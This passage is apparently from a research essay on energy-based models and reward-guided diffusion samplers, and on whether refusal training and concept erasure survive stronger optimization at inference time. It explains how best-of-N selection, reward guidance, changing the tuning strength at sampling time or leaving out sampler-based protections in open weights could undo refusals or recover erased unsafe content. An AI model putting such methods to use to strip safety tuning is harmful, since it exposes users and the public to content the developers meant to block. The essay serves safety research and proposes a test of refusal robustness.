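An image classifier scores an image for each possible label. An attacker builds an adversarial example by computing the gradient of one label's score with respect to the pixels, changing the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeating. An energy-based model generates an image by moving the pixels down the gradient of the energy. If the energy is the negative of the label's score, the two procedures are the same computation.

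The attacker typically starts from a real photograph and makes only changes too small to notice. The generator starts from noise and can change the image much more, so it has even more room to find an image that the network misjudges.

Tiny changes can be enough because an image contains so many numbers. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. Suppose a score were a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights of equal size. Changing every number by the same small amount in the direction that raises the score would move the score about 55 times as far as changing them in random directions, because the effects add up instead of mostly cancelling.

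In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) started from noise and followed the gradient until a network was more than 90% confident that the image showed a car. They did this with three networks. An ordinary classifier produced unstructured noise. A classifier with adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels, produced images with some structure that still looked unrealistic. The third network was a classifier also trained as an energy-based model, and its images had recognizable features of cars. Because the procedure was the same for all three, the difference came from the training.

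### Correcting the energy where descent goes

These image experiments date from 2019 to 2022 and are now mostly of historical interest, but newer energy-based models rely on the same idea. Grathwohl and colleagues began by reading an energy off an ordinary classifier. If $f(x)[y]$ is the score for label $y$, they define

$E(x) = -\log \sum_y \exp f(x)[y]$

so an image has low energy when at least one label scores highly. Ordinary training hardly constrains this number, because it only compares the scores of different labels for the same image. Adding 100 to every label's score for some patch of noise would change no prediction, yet it would lower the energy of the noise by 100.

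To fix the energy, they added a second loss, with the gradient

$\nabla_\theta E(x^+) - \nabla_\theta E(x^-)$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $x^+$ is a training image and $x^-$ is an image that the program has just reached by 20 steps of noisy descent. Training lowers the energy of the first and raises the energy of the second. If descent finds a strange image that the network rates highly, the next update makes the network rate it lower. Grathwohl and colleagues point out that adversarial training works in much the same way, since it also uses gradients to find inputs that the network misjudges and then corrects the network on them.

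Adding the right amount of noise to descent turns it into Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that in theory visits each image in proportion to its probability. In practice, researchers choose the noise separately from the step size to make training faster. At the step size Grathwohl and colleagues used, Langevin dynamics requires noise about 140 times stronger than they added, so their sampler was very close to a minimizer.

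This kind of training did make networks more robust. Du and Mordatch (2019), in *Implicit Generation and Modeling with Energy-Based Models*, tested an image model with no adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Under the strongest attacks, it classified images more accurately than a leading adversarially trained network. However, it was right only 49.6% of the time even without an attack. Grathwohl and colleagues also objected that the attacker hadn't used gradients through the descent steps with which the model cleans up an image before classifying it. (Du and Mordatch had found that including those steps made the attack less successful.)

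Grathwohl and colleagues did give the attacker those gradients. Their model classified 92.9% of ordinary images correctly, against 95.8% for a standard network, but was considerably more robust. Cleaning up each image for ten steps made it more robust still, although for many attack sizes it remained less robust than adversarially trained networks. Training was also unstable, and the researchers regularly had to restart it.

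*Adversarial Training Improves Joint Energy-Based Generative Modelling* (2022) later combined the two kinds of training. To generate an image, the program uses an adversarial attack to turn noise into an example of a chosen class, then minimizes the energy of the result. Adversarial training made the model more stable and robust, and improved its images.

### Running descent for longer than in training

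Correcting the energy at the points that descent reaches protects only those points. A simple case shows why the number of steps matters. Suppose a program starts at 0 and takes one step of size $\alpha$, and training requires the step to land on the right answer $y$. Both of these energies meet the requirement:

$E_1(\hat y) = \frac{(\hat y - y)^2}{2\alpha}, \qquad E_2(\hat y) = -\frac{y\,\hat y}{\alpha}$

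With $E_1$, the slope at $y$ is zero, so further steps change nothing. With $E_2$, the slope is the same everywhere, so the prediction moves on to $2y$, then $3y$, and the energy keeps falling as the answer gets worse. The training loss is zero in both cases. Random starting points would show that $E_2$ is bad, because it moves every starting point by the same distance and so reaches $y$ only from 0.

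Dai and Du warn that training on a limited number of descent steps doesn't guarantee that a longer descent will improve predictions. Short descents also stay near their starting points, so training seldom finds and corrects low-energy regions farther away. One method they describe, Equilibrium Matching, trains the slope directly. It mixes real data with noise in varying proportions and trains the network to predict the downhill direction from each mixture, with a slope of zero at the data. Descent should then stop at realistic outputs, at least along paths that such mixtures cover.

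Du and Mordatch found that images became oversaturated when they sampled for a large number of steps. This happened although they had started 95% of descents during training from stored results of earlier ones, so that some images went through far more steps than a single run provides. They also warn that descent finds minima that artificially inflate the Inception Score, a measure of image quality that another neural network computes. This looks like a mild form of reward hacking, although nobody was optimizing that score.

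Their model also assigned some strange images too low an energy. They measured how reliably its energy separated real photographs from other images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 1 against random noise but only 0.30 against images of a single color, so the single-color image had lower energy than the photograph in about 70% of pairs. PixelCNN++, an autoregressive image model, scored 0 against single-color images because it always rated them as more likely than the photographs. As with the odd string in the earlier example, such a mistake matters far more when a program minimizes energy than when it samples.

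Grathwohl and colleagues proposed detecting unusual inputs by how steeply the energy changes around them, since a very likely but untypical image should sit on a sharp peak of probability. For their model, this detected unfamiliar images better than the energy itself did. But it would be a poor check on a minimizer's output, because the slope is zero at any minimum, so the detector would classify a strange image at a false minimum as normal.

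In 2019, Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues studied the effect of longer runs in *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*. They could easily train networks to produce realistic images after a short run of noisy descent from random starts, but on long runs the images no longer resembled the training data. The short run and the energy worked together as a generator, but the energy alone did not describe realistic images well. They also trained networks whose long runs stayed realistic, by carefully tuning the noise during training. Images can therefore stay realistic when runs go past the training length, but good results at that length don't show that they will.

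### The most probable translation

Text models had a comparable problem long before large energy-based ones existed. Translation programs normally use beam search to find a high-probability sentence. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) instead used an exact search for the most probable output of an English–German model. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was the empty string, so beam search had produced sensible translations partly because it failed to find the most probable one.

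Long texts are at a disadvantage because every additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If a good translation has 25 tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 70%, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.013%. An empty string with a probability of 0.02% is then more probable than the translation, although sampling would return it only about once in 5,000 attempts.

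This result shows that a model can be trained well by every usual measure and still have an absurd optimum. It doesn't by itself show that minimizing makes a model dangerous, since an empty answer to a harmful request would be safe. Eikema and Aziz (2020) later questioned the goal of finding the most probable text in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*. They proposed sampling many translations and picking the one that agrees best with the others, which makes an isolated odd text unlikely to be chosen.

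### Planning in learned world models

A world model is a network that predicts how a situation will change when an agent, such as a robot, takes a given action. A planner can chain these predictions together, assign a cost to the predicted final state, and adjust the actions by gradient descent to minimize that cost. The cost serves as the energy, and the actions are the input that descent changes. Yann LeCun has proposed building AI systems around this kind of planning. A plan can have a low predicted cost because it would take the robot somewhere useful, or because it leads to situations that the model predicts badly.

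Even choosing the best-looking plan from a fixed list tends to select one whose estimate is too favorable. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's estimate of each has independent, normally distributed error, the best-looking plan will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations of that error on average. Gradient descent can exploit errors more effectively because it adjusts the plan in whatever direction improves the estimate.

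One early remedy was to keep plans close to the agent's experience. In *Regularizing Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*, Boney, Kannala and Ilin (2020) trained an energy function on changes of state that the agent had seen, then added it to the objective that the planner minimizes. This penalized plans that relied on unfamiliar changes. The added energy serves the same purpose as the KL penalty in preference tuning.

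A newer approach is to improve the world model on the inputs it receives during planning. Training teaches the model to predict the next state in recorded data, but a planner uses it to evaluate action sequences that are not in that data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) generates additional training data to narrow this gap. On a range of object manipulation and navigation tasks, gradient-based planning then matched or beat a standard gradient-free search method in a tenth of the time.

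Du and Mordatch had also used an energy to predict a simulated robot hand's movements from its actions. Over many steps, these predictions stayed closer to the true range of states than an ordinary network's did, with an average distance of 8.97 compared with 19.75. Du and Mordatch didn't optimize the actions, so this experiment doesn't show whether a planner could have exploited the energy.

### Energy-based language models

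Researchers applied these lessons to the language models of 2025 and 2026 by training through the descent itself. Gladstone and colleagues apply the usual next-token loss to the prediction at the end of each token's descent, and adjust the weights by backpropagating through every step. They compare their network to both halves of a generative adversarial network, a system in which a generator learns to fool a discriminator. Their network acts as the discriminator when it computes the energy and as the generator when it follows the energy's gradient. The loss on the final prediction keeps the descent from merely fooling the energy function, because it trains the descent to end at the correct token.

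Gladstone and colleagues added random noise to the descent, varied the size and number of steps, and kept a buffer of earlier predictions to simulate longer runs, all to shape the energy beyond a single narrow path. They removed these techniques one at a time and tested the models on a bracket-matching task unlike the training text. The table shows by what percentage perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the actual next token, improved when the program used more computation at inference time.

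| Training | More steps | More steps, keeping the lowest-energy candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 7.19 | 18.7 |
| Without noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Without the buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 |
| With a fixed number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 |
| With a fixed step size | −1.47 | 0.19 |

Extra steps improved some of these models by more than 14% and made one slightly worse, although they share an architecture. Varying the step size made the largest difference. The noise and the buffer reduced the gain from a single long descent, but they helped when the program ran several descents and kept the result with the lowest energy. That suggests they made the energy a more reliable measure of the quality of finished predictions.

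On data unlike the training text, longer descent and selection together improved perplexity by as much as 29%. The benefit of choosing among five candidates also grew as the models trained on more data, from 4–8% to 10–14%. These results are encouraging signs that a learned energy can withstand some optimization. But five candidates is a light test, because learned rewards in best-of-N experiments often fail only at much larger N. Perplexity also measures how well a model predicts existing text, and a model can predict harmful text as accurately as any other text.

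In *NRGPT*, Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025) stay closer to an ordinary transformer. Their network applies one block of layers repeatedly, and each pass moves every token's internal representation along the gradient of an energy until it represents the next token. They run a fixed number of steps and deliberately stop short of the minimum because they want varied outputs. They prove that steps of a certain restricted form lower the energy once the representations of earlier tokens have settled. But they also report that models that follow true gradient descent don't necessarily perform best. A model can therefore have an energy in its design without minimizing it closely, and a safety argument that assumes minimization may not apply to it.

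The largest of these models is OpenEBFM, which Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026) released in October 2026 in sizes up to 1.03 billion parameters. For each token, the program draws a random vector, moves it down the gradient of an energy, and passes the result to a second output of the same network, which gives a probability for every possible next token. The listed settings use a single step with no added noise. The largest version, trained on one of three text collections, averaged 44.7% on 19 question-answering tasks, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary transformer of the same depth.

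The training loss in OpenEBFM depends on the energy only through that one step. It doesn't specify how low the energy should be for a good continuation, or what should happen on a second step, so the model is open to the kind of ambiguity in the example with $E_1$ and $E_2$. Its random starting vectors reduce the ambiguity but don't necessarily remove it. Pu and colleagues report no results for additional steps.

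All of these language models use descent to predict one token at a time, and a program can then sample from the predicted probabilities as usual. None of them searches for the whole answer with the lowest energy, so the extreme failures of exact minimization need not arise. Pu and colleagues hope to extend their design to blocks of text, which they expect to be safer because the program could use the energy to check a whole sentence against safety constraints. This could catch harm that no single token reveals. But the program could also search among sentences and find one whose energy is wrongly low, so the benefit depends on training the energy against the sentences such a search finds.

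Testing larger models will take some engineering. Training through descent requires gradients of gradients, and common software for splitting a model across several chips doesn't yet support them efficiently. Pu and colleagues could therefore train only models that fit in the memory of one Nvidia H200.

### Energies over hidden reasoning states

Other models apply descent to a hidden state that represents a partly solved problem. A second part of the network, the decoder, translates the state into an answer. This adds another way to fail, because descent may produce states that the decoder can't translate correctly.

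*Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) reports such a failure on logic puzzles with five variables. The decoder scored about 95% when it worked directly from the encoded puzzle, but about 56% after 200 steps of descent on a learned energy. The decoder was trained only on encoded puzzles, and descent moved the state into regions outside its training data. The energy was trained separately, without information about whether the decoded answers were correct, and it was only weakly related to correctness.

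This is a small, single-author study with some inconsistencies. The paper describes accuracy as falling during descent in one place and constant in another. It also defines the score as the share of clauses satisfied. But random guessing satisfies 87.5% of clauses with three different variables, so the 56% is probably the share of puzzles solved completely. Johansson proposes training the decoder on states from the end of descent and adding a penalty for moving too far from the encoded puzzle, but gives no results for either.

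*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) trains the energy and decoder together on the states that descent visits. The models have 1.8 to 7 million parameters and solve Sudoku, mazes and similar puzzles. On Sudoku, they train with up to four segments of descent, or at most 78 steps, and are tested with up to 64 segments, or 1,344 steps. Accuracy kept rising well beyond the training length, with diminishing gains, and reached 99.4% with one attempt. Keeping the lowest-energy result of five attempts raised it to 99.9%. This is the clearest evidence so far that a learned energy can support much longer descent than was used in training.

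The design that makes this possible includes a loss for convergence. The program measures $r$, the average relative change in the state over the last few steps, and converts it into a score

$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\delta - r}{\kappa}\right)$

which is near 1 when the state has settled. Training pushes $p$ towards 1 if the current answer is correct and towards 0 if it is wrong. With the Sudoku settings, $\delta = 0.25$ and $\kappa = 0.05$, a state that changes by 10% per step gets a score of 0.95, and one that changes by 40% gets 0.05. The model thus learns to stop at right answers and to keep moving away from wrong ones.

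Removing this loss cut single-attempt accuracy from 99.0% to 45.3% in a version of the model without the most elaborate training. Fixing the step size lowered it only to 97.6%. When Chen and colleagues replaced gradient descent with a directly learned update, accuracy fell to 60.1%, although they kept settings designed for the energy-based version.

Descent can still settle on wrong answers, but these usually had higher energy, so picking the lowest-energy attempt worked almost as well as picking with the solution known. The program can stop as soon as the energy's slope is nearly zero. On Sudoku, this used less than a tenth of the computation with no loss of accuracy.

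In the maze experiments, the learned energy had a flaw that more descent would not have fixed. The total energy was a sum of one term per cell, and the network learned negative terms for cells on the path. Each additional path cell lowered the total, so a long detour could have lower energy than the shortest route. Chen and colleagues fixed this by forcing every term to be positive. The translation model had the reverse problem: each added word raised the energy, so the empty string could have the lowest energy. When an energy is a sum over parts, its minimum may depend as much on the number of parts as on their quality. In a chatbot, this could favor a short refusal or a long harmful answer.

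Sudoku is also an unusually favorable case. Each puzzle has one solution, a program can check it exactly, and the researchers turned 1,000 training puzzles into about a million by transformations that keep them valid. A convergence loss for refusals would need answers labeled as acceptable or harmful, probably by a learned judge. Descent would then settle on harmful answers that the judge mislabeled as acceptable as readily as on answers that were acceptable.

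### Refusal training for energy-based models

No published study seems to have applied refusal training or preference tuning to a language model that minimizes an energy, or tested whether such a model refuses harmful requests. The closest work is the fine-tuning of OpenEBFM on general conversations, multiple-choice questions and school mathematics, after which Pu and colleagues measured the model's prediction error but not its response to harmful requests. Gladstone and colleagues judged their language models mainly by perplexity after pretraining, and the puzzles that Chen and colleagues used contain no harmful requests.

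Ordinary refusal training should be possible, because these language models already learn from a next-token loss. Training on a refusal would adjust the energy so that descent leads to "I", then "can't", and so on. As with other models, this training would leave a gap for answers that have already begun to comply. The loss also doesn't cover descent steps beyond those used in training.

Preference tuning is slightly harder. The probability that OpenEBFM gives to an answer depends on the random vectors it starts from, so DPO would have to use noisy probabilities. Using the same starting vectors for the tuned model and the reference model should cancel some of the noise, much as using the same maskings does for diffusion models.

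Dehmamy and colleagues suggest another route, saying that energy-based models make alignment natural through added penalty terms. A developer could train a separate score for harm, $H$, and have the program minimize

$E(x,y) + \lambda H(x,y)$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. This is appealing because it needs no change to the original energy. But descent then follows the gradient of $H$ as well, which is exactly how an attacker would look for a harmful text that $H$ rates as safe. The developer would have to train $H$ on the outputs of this descent, and repeat the process as the descent found new mistakes.

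OpenEBFM's weights are public, so researchers could test refusal training now. A suitable experiment would have five parts:

1. Choose a harmless rule, such as declining every question about cooking. A small model may fail to give dangerous help simply because it lacks the knowledge, whereas a usable recipe is within its reach and easy to recognize.
2. Fine-tune OpenEBFM on refusals of cooking questions and normal answers to other questions. Do the same with an ordinary transformer of similar size and training, until both break the rule on about 1% of new cooking questions.
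3. Without changing OpenEBFM's weights, increase the number of descent steps from one to 64, and try several step sizes. Then repeat with several random starts per token, keeping the one that reaches the lowest energy.
4. At each setting, count how often the model answers a cooking question, how often it declines other questions, and how often its text stops making sense.
5. Repeat the fine-tuning with random numbers and sizes of steps, and compare the results.

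Three thousand cooking questions would be enough to detect an increase in failures from 1% to 2%, a difference of about three standard errors. Preference tuning could be tested the same way, using pairs in which the refusal is the preferred answer.

If failures rose with the number of steps while the text stayed sensible, the refusals would depend on the decoder settings used in training. If the second round of fine-tuning prevented the rise, varying the number of steps during fine-tuning would be an easy remedy. OpenEBFM might also produce nonsense after a few extra steps, because it was trained with only one. We would learn little about refusals from that result, so the experiment should include a model whose pretraining varied the number of steps, as in the work of Gladstone and colleagues.

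## Evidence from image generators steered by a reward

Nobody seems to have tested refusals in a language model that minimizes an energy. The closest evidence on how strong optimization at inference time affects a trained generator comes from image diffusion models, which researchers have steered with learned scores since about 2021. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over a few dozen steps. A program can optimize a score during these steps, often by following the score's gradient.

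### Adding a reward's gradient

An image is a list of continuous numbers, so a program can compute how each small change to a half-finished image would affect its score. Guidance adds this gradient to the model's own direction at every denoising step:

$\nabla \log p_t(x_t) + w\,\nabla r(\hat{x}_0(x_t))$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image, the first term is the direction given by the model, $\hat{x}_0$ is the model's current estimate of the finished image, $r$ is the score and $w$ is the weight. In classifier guidance, $r$ is the log probability that a classifier gives to a label such as "cat". In reward guidance, it is a reward model's rating. Classifier-free guidance, a widely used variant, needs no second network because it replaces the gradient with the difference between the model's predictions with and without the user's prompt.

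The usual aim is to produce each image $x$ with probability proportional to $p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}$, which is also the distribution preference tuning aims for when $\lambda = 1/\beta$. Doing this exactly requires averaging $e^{\lambda r}$ over every finished image that a noisy image could become. Nobody can compute that average, so programs estimate it from one or a few guesses at the finished image.

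*Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) proves that this shortcut causes over-optimization even when the reward contains no mistakes. Suppose some feature of the images is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, and the reward is $-(x-a)^2$, which is highest at $a$. If $\lambda\sigma^2 = 1$, correct guidance moves the feature's average 67% of the way to $a$ and reduces its variance to 33% of the original value. The shortcut, which uses only one guess, moves the average 108% of the way, past $a$, and reduces the variance to 14%. If $\lambda\sigma^2 = 3$, correct guidance reduces the variance to 14%, but the shortcut reduces it to 0.25%, so the images become almost identical in that feature.

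More guesses help very slowly. With $k$ guesses, the results differ from those with one guess by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$, so going from 8 guesses to 4,096 only doubles the possible correction. A better remedy is to weaken the reward early, while the finished image is still uncertain:

$\lambda_t = \frac{\lambda}{1 + 2\lambda\,\sigma_{1|t}^2}$

where $\sigma_{1|t}^2$ is the remaining variance of the finished image at time $t$. In the first example, the weight starts at a third of $\lambda$ and rises to $\lambda$ by the end. This corrects the error exactly for a normal distribution with equal variance in all directions, and needs no extra computation.

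Dandapanthula and Boffi also tried the schedule on FLUX.1, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. When the reward was blueness, ordinary guidance removed the orange from a fox's fur. With the schedule, which weakens the reward early on, the fox stayed orange while its sweater and the background turned blue. Another reward favored brightness in one part of the picture, and ordinary guidance increased it by removing a welder from the scene. These results are mostly example images, so they illustrate the theory better than they measure the size of the effect.

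Guidance has a second fault, which seems opposite to the first. Suppose the images fall into two well-separated groups of equal size, and the reward is constant within each group but higher by $R$ in the first. Correct guidance would produce an image from the first group with probability $1/(1+e^{-\lambda R})$, or 95% if $\lambda R = 3$. Guidance with any finite number of guesses does so 50% of the time, because the reward's gradient is zero within each group. Best-of-N selects an image from the first group with probability $1 - 2^{-N}$, which is 97% for five images.

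### Searching over the starting noise

Many image generators always produce the same image from the same starting noise. A program can therefore search for noise that leads to a high score without changing the denoising. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways to do this. Random search is best-of-N over starting noises. Zero-order search tries small changes to the best noise found so far and keeps any improvement. Search over paths adds fresh noise to partly denoised images and continues from the best results.

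Their table for random search on FLUX.1 shows how the choice of score affects the results. For each of 200 prompts, the program picked the highest-scoring of about 96 images. The aesthetic score rates visual appeal, CLIPScore rates the match with the prompt, and ImageReward is trained on broader human preferences. A separate language model graded the chosen images out of 100.

| Score used to pick | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Separate grader |
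|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.3 |
| Aesthetic | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.0 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.2 |
| ImageReward | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.1 |
| Average rank on all three | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.2 |

Picking images by either aesthetic score or CLIPScore slightly lowered the other score, which Ma and colleagues call verifier hacking. The separate grader still rated the selected images higher in every case. On a test of compositional prompts, picking by aesthetic score did more harm, lowering the score for correct textures from 0.63 to 0.58.

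Search by gradient goes much further. Direct noise optimization (DNO) generates an image, computes the gradient of its score with respect to the noise, adjusts the noise and repeats. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, ran 50 rounds of this on Stable Diffusion v1.5 to raise the aesthetic score of animal pictures. They compared it with best-of-50, with two fine-tuning methods, and with their own method, MIRA. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the result to an ordinary image from the same model. (This CLIPScore uses a different scale.)

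| Method | Aesthetic | CLIPScore | Preferred to the ordinary image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.37 | not reported | – |
| DDPO (reinforcement learning) | 5.62 | 24.9 | 51% |
| Diffusion-DPO | 5.93 | 25.3 | 49% |
| Best of 50 | 6.11 | 24.1 | 56% |
| DNO | 9.04 | 23.0 | 42% |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 26.0 | 60% |

DNO raised the score five times as much as best-of-50 did, with no sign that the images were better. The high-scoring picture for a prompt about a fly contained no fly, and when the reward was for darkness, DNO produced almost completely black images. The preference rates of 42% and 56% come from only 45 prompts (19 and 25 wins), so neither is clearly different from half. GPT-4o was also instructed to mark down vivid colors and saturation, which are typical faults of DNO. But 100 human volunteers who had no such instructions preferred MIRA's images to DNO's 80% of the time. On the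 larger model SDXL, with a different reward, they preferred MIRA's images only 56% of the time.

DNO included a penalty meant to keep the noise looking like ordinary random noise. Zhai and colleagues explain that this isn't enough, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different image. MIRA instead penalizes an estimate of how far the distribution of finished images has moved. On a standard measure of that drift, DNO scored 0.281 and MIRA 0.063. The tradeoff is a much smaller gain in the reward, less than half that of best-of-50.

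The high dimension of images also helps explain the failures. *Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) points out that pixels and noise have little structure, so an optimizer can raise the reward with meaningless perturbations. Its method instead optimizes the representation of an empty text prompt, where changes are more likely to be meaningful. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack, and its method smooths the reward model's response to small changes. In its example, training against the smoothed reward improved every quality measure, while training against the original raised one and lowered the rest.

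### Keeping the best of several partly denoised images

A third approach denoises several images at once. At intervals, the program estimates how good each finished image will be, copies the promising ones and drops the others. Researchers call the images "particles" and the method sequential Monte Carlo. The method works with or without gradients.

Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, combine particle sampling with guidance in a method called DAS. They found that fine-tuning on a reward usually gave high scores but little variety and poor results on other rewards. Ordinary guidance kept the variety but raised the score less. DAS did well on both score and variety. Much of its success depends on tempering, which multiplies the reward by a factor that rises gradually from 0 to 1. Without tempering, DAS over-optimized the aesthetic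 score even with 32 particles, and its ImageReward scores were low. With tempering, four or eight particles were enough to score well on both rewards.

The two faults in the theory can reconcile the finding that guidance optimizes too little with the proof that it optimizes too much. Guidance can overshoot within one group of images while failing to reach a better group. Kim and colleagues also saw guidance miss high rewards in a toy problem with several separate groups. The remedies agree more clearly, since tempering and Dandapanthula and Boffi's schedule both keep the reward weak until the model can predict the finished image well.

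One experiment in Kim and colleagues is closer to preference tuning, because the program had to learn the reward from only 1,024 aesthetic ratings. A leading fine-tuning method scored slightly higher than DAS on aesthetics (6.88 versus 6.77), but much lower on ImageReward (−0.31 versus 1.25), which neither method optimized. DAS's images were also more varied, with an average distance between them of 0.66, compared with 0.51 for fine-tuning.

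Zhai and colleagues compared DAS and MIRA at equal running time. GPT-4o rated DAS better in 62% of cases when the reward was the aesthetic score, but rated MIRA better in nearly 80% when the reward was brightness or darkness. The brightness and darkness rewards conflict with most prompts, so a method that works well under one reward may still fail under a cruder one.

Selection without gradients can be effective with few particles. In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) used ImageReward scores to select samples, then measured how accurately the images followed their prompts. A model with 0.8 billion parameters and three particles beat a fine-tuned model with 2.6 billion. Selection improved a measure other than the reward it optimized.

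The extra selection steps may not be worth the time they take. Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Flash-BoN*, note that most comparisons include the generator's computation but not the scoring network's. When they gave every method the same running time, plain best-of-N matched or beat several methods that score images partway through generation.

Across these experiments, methods that choose among images the model already produces cause the least damage, because the model limits their options. Methods that follow gradients can reach images the model would almost never produce. Weakening the reward early, smoothing it, or penalizing drift in the finished images reduces the damage. Combining several rewards also helps, but the errors they share remain.

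The problem also occurs outside diffusion models. *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (2025) reports verifier hacking in search over autoregressive image models, with the least hacking when ImageReward or a large vision-language model scored the images. The problem can also occur without search at inference time. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training against any of the rewards it tested led to unrealistic artifacts that scored highly.

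### Preference tuning under a changed sampler

Developers also build preferences into an image model's weights, as they do for chatbots. Ma and colleagues added search to a version of SDXL that had already been tuned with DPO. Tuning had raised PickScore, a measure of human preference, from 22.39 to 22.54. Picking from about 32 images raised it to 23.54. The other two scores in their table also rose, but the search optimized all three, so the gains don't show that other qualities survived. Since this modest search raised PickScore nearly seven times as much as tuning did, a search for something the tuning discouraged might undo the tuning's effect.

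A sampler can also change the strength of the tuning directly. *DeRaDiff* tunes a model, then imitates stronger or weaker KL penalties during sampling, with no further training. At the optimum of preference tuning, the ratio of tuned to reference probability is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so raising that ratio to the power $\gamma$ gives the optimum for a penalty of $\beta/\gamma$. For the invented model that refuses 83% of the time after tuning, $\gamma = 0.5$ would cut the refusal rate to 53%. Adjusting $\gamma$ could help a developer choose a safer setting, but someone with access to both the tuned and reference models could also choose a less safe one.

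*Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) presents a way to reuse one model's tuning on another. Ordinary post-training ties each reward to one version of one model, so developers must repeat it whenever the model changes. The paper's method derives a reward from a weaker model's versions before and after tuning, then uses it to steer a stronger model without changing the stronger model's weights. If this worked for safety tuning, a developer could apply that tuning to a new generator without retraining it. The experiments concern preference and image quality, so they don't show whether the method works for safety tuning.

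### Removing unsafe concepts

Developers of image generators also try to remove unwanted concepts, such as nudity or a living artist's style, from what a model can produce. They usually do this by fine-tuning the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to parts of the image. When asked for a removed concept, the model still produces an image, but without that concept.

*M-ErasureBench* (2025) concludes that current methods mostly break the link between a concept and the words for it, without fully removing the concept. Attackers can therefore often recover the content with inputs unlike those used in training. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that MACE, which trains on unsafe images as well as words, was the second most robust method tested. It attributes this to MACE acting directly on image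 content, which makes the method less dependent on how a prompt is worded.

Removing a concept more robustly tends to damage other content. *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that training against more adversarial prompts made removal more robust but distorted more unrelated images. It also describes the extreme case of a model that is trivially robust because it can't produce coherent images. Tests of removal therefore need to measure the quality of ordinary images too.

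*OPSD-Erase* (2026) trains the model on the partly denoised images it reaches while sampling. This reduced unsafe outputs and kept ordinary ones useful. The same principle worked for half-written harmful answers in diffusion language models. But a different sampler or guidance weight can produce partly denoised images that the training may not have covered.

Changing the guidance weight is a particular concern because classifier-free guidance multiplies the effect of the prompt. If removal has only reduced a concept's effect, a larger weight will magnify what remains. No published test seems to vary the sampler or guidance weight while keeping the model's parameters fixed after concept removal. Evaluations often use one standard setting. For example, *Concept Corrector* (2025) normally uses a single sampler with 50 steps and generates one image per prompt, so it would also miss most rare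 failures.

*Concept Corrector* removes concepts during sampling instead of changing the weights. Negative guidance also does this, by steering away from a concept. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) expresses this guidance as the reward $\log(1 - g(x))$, where $g(x)$ is the probability that image $x$ contains the concept. With $\lambda = 1$, this multiplies the image's probability by $1 - g(x)$. An image that is 99% likely to contain the concept becomes 100 times less likely relative to one that certainly doesn't contain it.

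Unlike a reward for blueness or beauty, this reward can't rise above zero, so an image clearly free of the concept gains nothing from further optimization. But following the gradient could still lead to an unsafe image that the classifier wrongly rates as safe. Anyone running open weights can also leave out the protection, because it is part of the sampler.

### From images to text

Reward-weighted sampling uses the same mathematics for images and text, and optimizing a flawed score is a risk for both. The clearest difference is that words, unlike pixels, can't change by small amounts, so most gradient methods don't apply directly to finished text. Those methods could apply to energy-based language models, so DNO's failures are more relevant to those models than to ordinary chatbots.

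Selection is easier to apply to text models. Singhal and colleagues used it to steer a text diffusion model towards a kind of undesirable text, which went from appearing in almost none of the model's outputs to appearing in most of them. The experiment measured the content of the text, not whether the model refused harmful requests.

Scoring a half-finished text is harder than it sounds. One method, which *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance* (2026) describes for masked diffusion, completes the text $N$ times and combines the results as

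$\hat{r}(x_t) = \log \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp r(x_0^{(j)})$

where $x_0^{(j)}$ is the $j$th completion. If one completion in 100 is harmful, eight completions have only an 8% chance of including one. A safety score that relies on a few completions would usually miss the danger at that stage.

Successful concept removal leaves little for a search to find, whereas refusal training usually leaves the model with the knowledge it declines to share. Refusals and harmful answers are therefore more like the two separate groups of images, because the model can still produce both. If a score is nearly flat within each group, following its gradient may refine an answer without turning a refusal into a harmful answer or the reverse. Selecting among samples can easily switch between the groups, so a chatbot that usually refuses could be more vulnerable to best-of-N with a bad score than to gentle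 guidance with the same score.

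## Arguments from design about optimizing architectures

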